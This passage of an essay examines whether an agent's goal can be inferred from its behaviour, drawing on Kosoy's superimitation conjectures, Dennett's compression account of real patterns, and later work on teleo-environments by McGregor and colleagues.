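The reader then found a counterexample to the first repair, using the agent that repeats action 1 because it wants an unbroken run of observation 1. One utility function gives an opening run of length k a value of 1 − 2^(−k), the other gives it 1 − 3^(−k), and both give an endless run a value of 1. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 3/4 to a world where action 1 always produces observation 1 and action 2 always produces observation 2. Then taking action 1 every time is optimal for both functions. But the functions are not locally equivalent around the endless run, because the difference in value between the endless run and a run of length k is (3/2)^k times as large under the first function as under the second, and this ratio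 keeps growing with k.

The difference would matter to a helper with more options. Suppose it can either guarantee a run of exactly one or take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an endless run and a 40 per cent chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both functions. The guaranteed run is worth 0.5 under the first function and 0.67 under the second, so the helper should gamble under the first and take the guaranteed run under the second. It can't tell from the agent's behaviour which function applies, because the agent takes action 1 under both.

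This agent's policy is extremely simple, so its g is close to zero under ADAM, Kosoy's measure without limits on computing. The example therefore refutes the first repair as stated, but not a version that also requires g to be infinite. The reader suspected that the problem would remain in that version, but found it hard to construct an example with an uncomputable policy. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of that version or of the other three repairs.

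A proof for perfect agents would still leave superimitation unsolved. Kosoy expects that an observer can infer a goal precisely only as g grows without limit, and an agent at that limit is already optimal, so nobody can improve on what it does. When g is finite, someone could pursue the agent's goal better than the agent does, but the goal remains somewhat ambiguous. Kosoy acknowledges that errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

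Kosoy proposes giving the helper an advantage over the original agent. It could have more actions or observations, but then it might be superhuman only because of its better inputs and outputs. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, so it can work out plans that the original could not. With either advantage, the helper may take actions that the original avoided. Her counterexample is not a problem when the agent is perfect, because the action it never takes is no better than those it takes. But an imperfect agent may avoid an action only because it failed to see how good the results would be. If the inferred utility function gives those results a value of 0, the helper will avoid the action too.

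## Is a goal that compresses behaviour really there?

Kosoy's conjectures are about whether behaviour can reveal an agent's goal precisely, so they assume that there is a goal to reveal. A sceptic could say that a goal is only a handy summary of what the agent does. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) looked for a position between the two. His argument is about beliefs and desires in general, and it relies on compression.

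Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but physicists find it very useful. Other points are defined just as exactly but are useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett has ever lost. He leaves open whether abstract points exist in some ultimate sense and asks why some of them deserve serious attention. His answer for beliefs and desires is that they describe a pattern in people's behaviour that we use to predict one another.

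### Six striped frames

To show when a pattern is real, Dennett printed six frames of dots, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The same program produced every frame. It printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, and it flipped the colour of some dots at random. In the version that Bedau and Humphreys (2008) reprint in *Emergence*, the noise levels for frames A to F are 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. Frame F shows no bars because a dot that flips half the time is equally likely to end up black or white, whatever its original colour.

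Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this message the bit map. By his criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds it. He describes frame D as alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white dots, except at dots 57, 88 and a few others. This is a two-part code, with the stripes in the first part and the exceptions in the second.

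The next table shows how many bits the exceptions take under two methods. One lists each flipped dot by its number. The other uses the code with a known error rate that earlier described the forager's wrong turns.

| Frame | Noise | Flipped dots | Bits to number each one | Bits with a known error rate | Bits saved, before stating the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 | 827 |
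| B | 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 | 0 |

If stating the stripes takes 30 bits, frame E still saves 47 bits, while the description of frame F is 30 bits longer than the bit map. (A receiver who doesn't know the noise level also needs the number of exceptions, which adds 5 to 7 bits.)

The code chosen for the exceptions can determine whether a description is shorter than the bit map. Numbering each flipped dot makes the descriptions of A, C and E longer than the bit map, although Dennett says that anyone can see the bars in A. His criterion still counts the bars as real because it requires only that some shorter description exists, but an observer who tried only this code would miss them.

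Giving a frame a short name does not create a pattern. Dennett points out that a general system of names must cover every possible 900-dot frame, so the longest names take 900 bits, even though the letter F on its own looks like a very brief description of frame F. The copying goal did badly in the forager's table for the same reason.

When an observer ascribes a goal to an agent, the goal corresponds to the stripes and the agent's departures from it correspond to the noise. The saving from compression measures how much the observer gains by treating the system as having a goal. A forager that makes two wrong turns in 20 is like a frame of 20 dots with two flipped, and a forager that turns at random is like frame F. However, working out what an agent would do from its goal requires a planner, while a simple loop is enough to print the stripes.

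### A chess player made of cells

The frames contain no agents, so Dennett turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick. A cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Predicting the grid from this rule is an example of what Dennett calls the physical stance, and in Life it never fails.

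Some groups of cells hold together. A glider is a group of five that travels diagonally across the grid, and an eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a lot with little work, although stray debris sometimes breaks these groups.

One could build a universal computer out of such parts and have it play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10^13 cells for a self-reproducing machine of this kind, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who knew the machine was playing chess could predict its moves by working out which would be best. This is the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting its actions from its beliefs and desires.

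This example matches two-part codes only loosely. The starting pattern of cells takes at most about 10^13 bits, and together with Conway's rule it determines every later state exactly. Knowing that the machine plays chess doesn't make this description much shorter, because a list of moves doesn't determine the cells. It does save the observer computation. Dennett contrasts finding a good chess move with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes around 10^18 steps. Kolmogorov complexity ignores those steps, and Kosoy's measure C, which counts the logarithm of running time, would count them as only about 60 bits.

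He also attributes beliefs and desires together. To predict that you will duck when someone throws a brick at you, an observer has to assume both that you see the brick and that you want to avoid it. The forager's code left out beliefs, but Kosoy's measures of intelligence include them.

### Two observers who both get rich

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as the stripes in frame E, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones takes for noise. He is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his pattern is much more complicated. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich with less calculation, because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong.

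Code lengths do give a reason to choose between the two patterns. For 900 dots, encoding the exceptions takes 823 bits under Jones's pattern and 258 under Brown's, so Brown's full description is shorter unless his pattern takes at least 566 more bits to state. With 9,000 dots, that threshold rises to about 5,660 bits, so Brown's description will eventually be shorter if his pattern continues to hold.

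Someone who bets at even odds, and always stakes the share of their money that makes it grow fastest, doubles it on average for every bit their pattern saves in code length. Jones saves 0.085 bits per dot and doubles his money about every 12 bets, while Brown saves 0.71 bits and doubles his about every 1.4. To keep up, Jones must place more than eight bets for each of Brown's. Whether he can depends on how long Brown's calculations take, which an ordinary code length doesn't include.

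In a second example, Brown and Jones both take the intentional stance towards a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, and each is right about equally often, but they fail on different occasions. Brown's account predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones's does not. If she kills herself, Jones can treat it as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that both accounts could be equally good and that "no deeper fact of the matter" would show which beliefs Ella really had. A closer look at her brain just before her death would support Brown's account, but Dennett regards that as giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed one.

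He doesn't think all interpretations are equally good. An observer can always defend a failing account by adding excuses, for example that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, but the account then becomes absurdly complicated. In a two-part code, each excuse adds bits.

Choosing the shortest code would nearly always produce a winner between Brown and Jones, but the result could be due to chance. If each account is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, then whenever they disagree about a choice between two options, the one that is right gains 3.2 bits on the other. If which one is right is as random as the toss of a fair coin, one account will typically lead by about 25 bits after 100 disagreements. An observer who halved a goal's weight for each extra bit of code would then give the leading account more than 30 million times the weight of the other, although neither predicts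 better in the long run.

A description that uses both accounts might be shorter still. Suppose Ella makes 1,000 choices, and each account predicts 100 of them wrongly. The accounts disagree about 100 choices. Listing the exceptions to one account takes 469 bits. An observer who has both accounts can be more confident when they agree and give the two options equal odds when they disagree, which takes 379 bits. If adding the second account takes fewer than 90 bits, the combination gives the shortest code, but it doesn't attribute a single set of desires to Ella.

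If two goals compress an agent's behaviour almost equally well, the conclusion we draw depends on how we interpret code lengths. Wallace treated them as probabilities, so for him the observer doesn't yet know which goal the agent has. For Dennett, there may be no further fact about which goal it has. Rissanen is closer to Dennett, because he refused to assume that any model was true.

### Patterns that add nothing

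Almost any goal that shortens the description of behaviour by a few bits counts as a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They want to accept only the patterns needed for a complete description of the world. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a pattern is real if it carries information about some data and no simpler pattern determines those data completely.

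This criterion rejects the forager's copying goal, which takes 22 bits, because "food unless a predator is near" determines the same policy and takes only 11. It accepts "food", which takes 5 bits, because no simpler goal determines the same policy.

Suñé and Martínez found that the criterion also accepts patterns full of useless material. Their example is a file that contains the same 600 megabytes of random data twice. A pattern made of the file's first 200 megabytes plus 200 megabytes of unrelated noise counts as real, because it carries information about the file and is shorter than the 600 megabytes needed to determine the whole file. Similarly, "food" with five meaningless bits attached would pass as a 10-bit goal, because no goal shorter than 11 bits determines the forager's policy.

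They suggest comparing patterns by what each adds to the others. A pattern Q is dispensable for data D if there is a simpler pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P)

which means that anyone who already has P gains nothing from Q. A real pattern is one that is not dispensable for at least one set of data. "Food" makes its padded version dispensable. But if the goals in the forager's table are the only candidates, both "food" and "food unless a predator is near" pass, since "food" is simpler and the longer goal adds the clause about predators. This result is closer to Dennett's view than to the rule that only the goal with the shortest code counts.

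The copying goal can also pass when the agent makes random mistakes. If a forager makes 100 wrong turns in 1,000 situations, its copying goal specifies where they happen and "food" does not, so no other goal makes the copying goal dispensable. Suñé and Martínez want to allow patterns that contain some noise, because scientists study such patterns. In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, clusters of two DNA bases recur about every ten bases. The exact spacing may be partly an accident, but the clusters affect how genes work. Suñé and Martínez also argue that two-part codes are the wrong tool for finding individual patterns, because these codes are meant to capture all the order in the data at once.

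In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) calls contrived examples that meet the definition of a pattern philosophically perverse patterns. She thinks they do no harm because a bare definition of patterns shouldn't decide which examples matter. The copying goal could be a harmless example of this kind for a philosopher, but a helper that has to act on an inferred goal needs some way to exclude it.

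### What counts as part of the description

Whether a pattern meets Dennett's criterion depends on the language used to describe the data. Petersen points out in *Composition as pattern* (2018) that any finite data have a pattern on some computer, since someone could build a computer that prints the data from a single bit.

Petersen replies that a small computer with nothing stored in it seems a more natural standard than one built around a particular string. Petersen also argues that animals of the same species should mostly compress the same things, because their brains are similar, and that evolution favours brains that can compress what matters for survival. A further reply compares the choice of computer to a frame of reference for velocity, which people usually don't need to mention. These replies seem adequate for tables and chairs, whose patterns save an enormous number of bits. They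 help less with goals, because the goal of getting food and the goal of copying a perfect food-seeker can differ by only a few bits.

He uses algorithmic statistics, the theory behind Kolmogorov's structure function, to say when several things make up one object. The program in the shortest description of some data is the pattern, and the further bits it reads are the noise. Petersen, in *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics*, works this out for a toy world with a row of cells, each black or white. A stretch of cells is an object if it meets three conditions:

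- Its shortest description is shorter than listing its cells.
- It can't be divided into parts whose descriptions together are no longer than its own.
- No longer stretch that contains it has a description as short as its own.

For example, 10,000 black cells next to the first 10,000 binary digits of π are two objects. Together they are easy to compress, but a joint description is no shorter than two separate ones.

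Petersen doesn't apply his account to goals, though he hopes to extend it to function and intentionality. If we did apply it to goals, a forager and a thermostat would not form a single agent that wants food and warmth, because we could describe them just as briefly with two separate goals. Two animals that hunt together might form a single agent if a shared goal explained how each animal's movements depend on the other's. A goal would be real only if the best description of everything around it included that goal, which is stricter than Dennett's requirement that a description using the goal be shorter than the bit map.

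In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse questions another step in Dennett's argument, which treats a simple high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The chess player in the Game of Life illustrates the difficulty, since its moves are much simpler than the states of its cells but don't determine them.

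In another paper, Millhouse proposes to judge a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as an instance of it. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary of his work, he does not consider compressibility sufficient on its own.

This idea would add a third part to the code for a goal. The forager's code takes "left" and "right" as given, but an observer of a real animal has to decide which movements count as turning left. With no limit on the interpretation, an observer could write a list pairing any 20 successive states of a rock with the correct turns towards food, and the rock would appear to be a perfect forager. But the list takes 20 bits, as many as the policy itself, so counting those bits would cancel the saving.

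### Does the mechanism matter?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the pattern in behaviour came from a matching pattern in the brain, written in an inner language. Dennett disagreed and illustrated why with another set of frames. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. Fairly sharp black bars appeared, although no step of the procedure included an instruction to draw bars.

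A careful observer could tell these frames from the original six, because some of the edges are a dot or so out of place. Dennett says it can still be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bars. Similarly, people may reason according to certain rules without having those rules written in their brains, just as a bird's wing works by the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He also thinks such patterns have causal power. A sign saying "Free Lunch" attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning is a better predictor of this than its colour or lettering.

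Researchers who want to define goal-directedness for AI systems disagree about a similar question. In one online exchange, a researcher argued that two systems must be equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in every possible situation. For example, if someone wants to know only whether another person will punch them, it doesn't matter whether that person's anger is real or perfectly simulated. On this view, a goal should be defined by behaviour alone, even though studying a system's internals is often the only practical way to predict its behaviour.

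His critic answered that two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave identically without thinking in much the same way. The exception is an infinite lookup table, but nobody could build one, and the critic didn't want to base everyday concepts on it. He compared AlphaGo with its neural network playing without search. Their moves in ordinary games may look alike, but knowing which one is playing helps predict what will happen in positions nobody has seen.

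The two-part code uses only the agent's policy, so it assigns the same goal to agents that behave the same way. If one forager finds food by smell and another makes the same turns by following a table of 1,000 stored turns, both get the goal "food". A table that saves hundreds of bits almost certainly didn't arise by chance. Something selected its entries, perhaps a designer or natural selection. The code shows that the entries serve the goal, but not whether the goal belongs to the table, which only stores turns, or to whatever selected them.

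The mechanism matters more when an observer has only a partial record. After seeing 20 of the 1,000 situations, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone what the forager would do in the other 980. Finding a sense of smell inside the forager, or a table with no useful entries for those situations, would mostly answer that question.

Kosoy's original measure depends only on the agent's policy. Her version for infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that are part of the physical world, also depends on the agent's source code. She first considers that this may make little difference, since the code may only locate the agent in the universe, but then argues that the physicalist measure is "far from purely behaviorist". In that version, the agent can use an outside computer as well as act on the world, and its policy includes the calculations it runs there, so Kosoy says the policy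 reflects something like the agent's conscious thoughts. She also requires those calculations to take place physically, though she suspects this condition may be too weak.

Another approach starts from the physical system, rather than testing whether the intentional stance predicts better than the physical one. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's internal states can represent beliefs about a partly hidden world, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) But McGregor, timorl and Virgo, in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), say that earlier work on interpreting internal states as beliefs found that the conditions for doing so were fairly weak and that the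 interpretations were not unique.

### A goal and beliefs for every behaviour

McGregor and colleagues consider only behaviour. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond, perhaps randomly, to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist ignores the system's real environment and looks for an imaginary one in which this behaviour would be the best possible. The imaginary environment has a success signal that the system can't see, and the system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. McGregor and colleagues call the environment and its signal together a teleo-environment. It represents what the system believes about the world and what it wants, and the two need not be separable.

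Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers the stronger requirement that a policy be better than all others, and proves that some teleo-environment meets it exactly when the policy makes no random choices. A policy that mixes two courses of action can't be the only best one, because each course would have to be just as good on its own. For a policy without random choices, the theorist can always use a teleo-environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. This interpretation is like the copying goal, except that it puts the description of the behaviour in the system's beliefs instead of its goal.

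McGregor and colleagues say that this result casts doubt on whether an observer can distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour, as the "Agents and Devices" experiments tried to do. Those experiments avoided the problem by allowing only four goals.

Their framework also shows how closely goals and beliefs can be linked. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once, and its first step has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the step succeeds, the agent enters world X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it enters world Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell which world it is in. World X is nine times as likely, but the agent should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. Choosing B raises its chance of at least one success from 90 to 100 per cent. An observer who didn't know this goal would think the agent firmly believed it was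 in world Y.

McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment explains a system's behaviour at one moment, an updated version always explains it at the next, provided that the update assumes there has been no success so far. They call this kind of updating value-laden filtering. A theorist can therefore keep one consistent account of the system as it learns, but many other accounts remain possible at every step.

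They say that their framework lacks a way to rank these accounts. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, and a definition that accepts every optimal fit can't express this difference. An observer could rank the accounts by code length, preferring the teleo-environment that takes the fewest bits. In a universal language, though, the trivial environment's description would be close to the shortest, just as the copying goal's is.

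McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power. One of their examples is a version of the absent-minded driver problem. In a simple form, a driver has to leave the road at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always leaves takes the wrong exit, and one who never leaves misses both. Leaving with a probability of one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. Random choices count as mistakes in the forager's code, but here they are part of the best way to reach the goal. An observer could recognise this only by knowing about the driver's poor memory.
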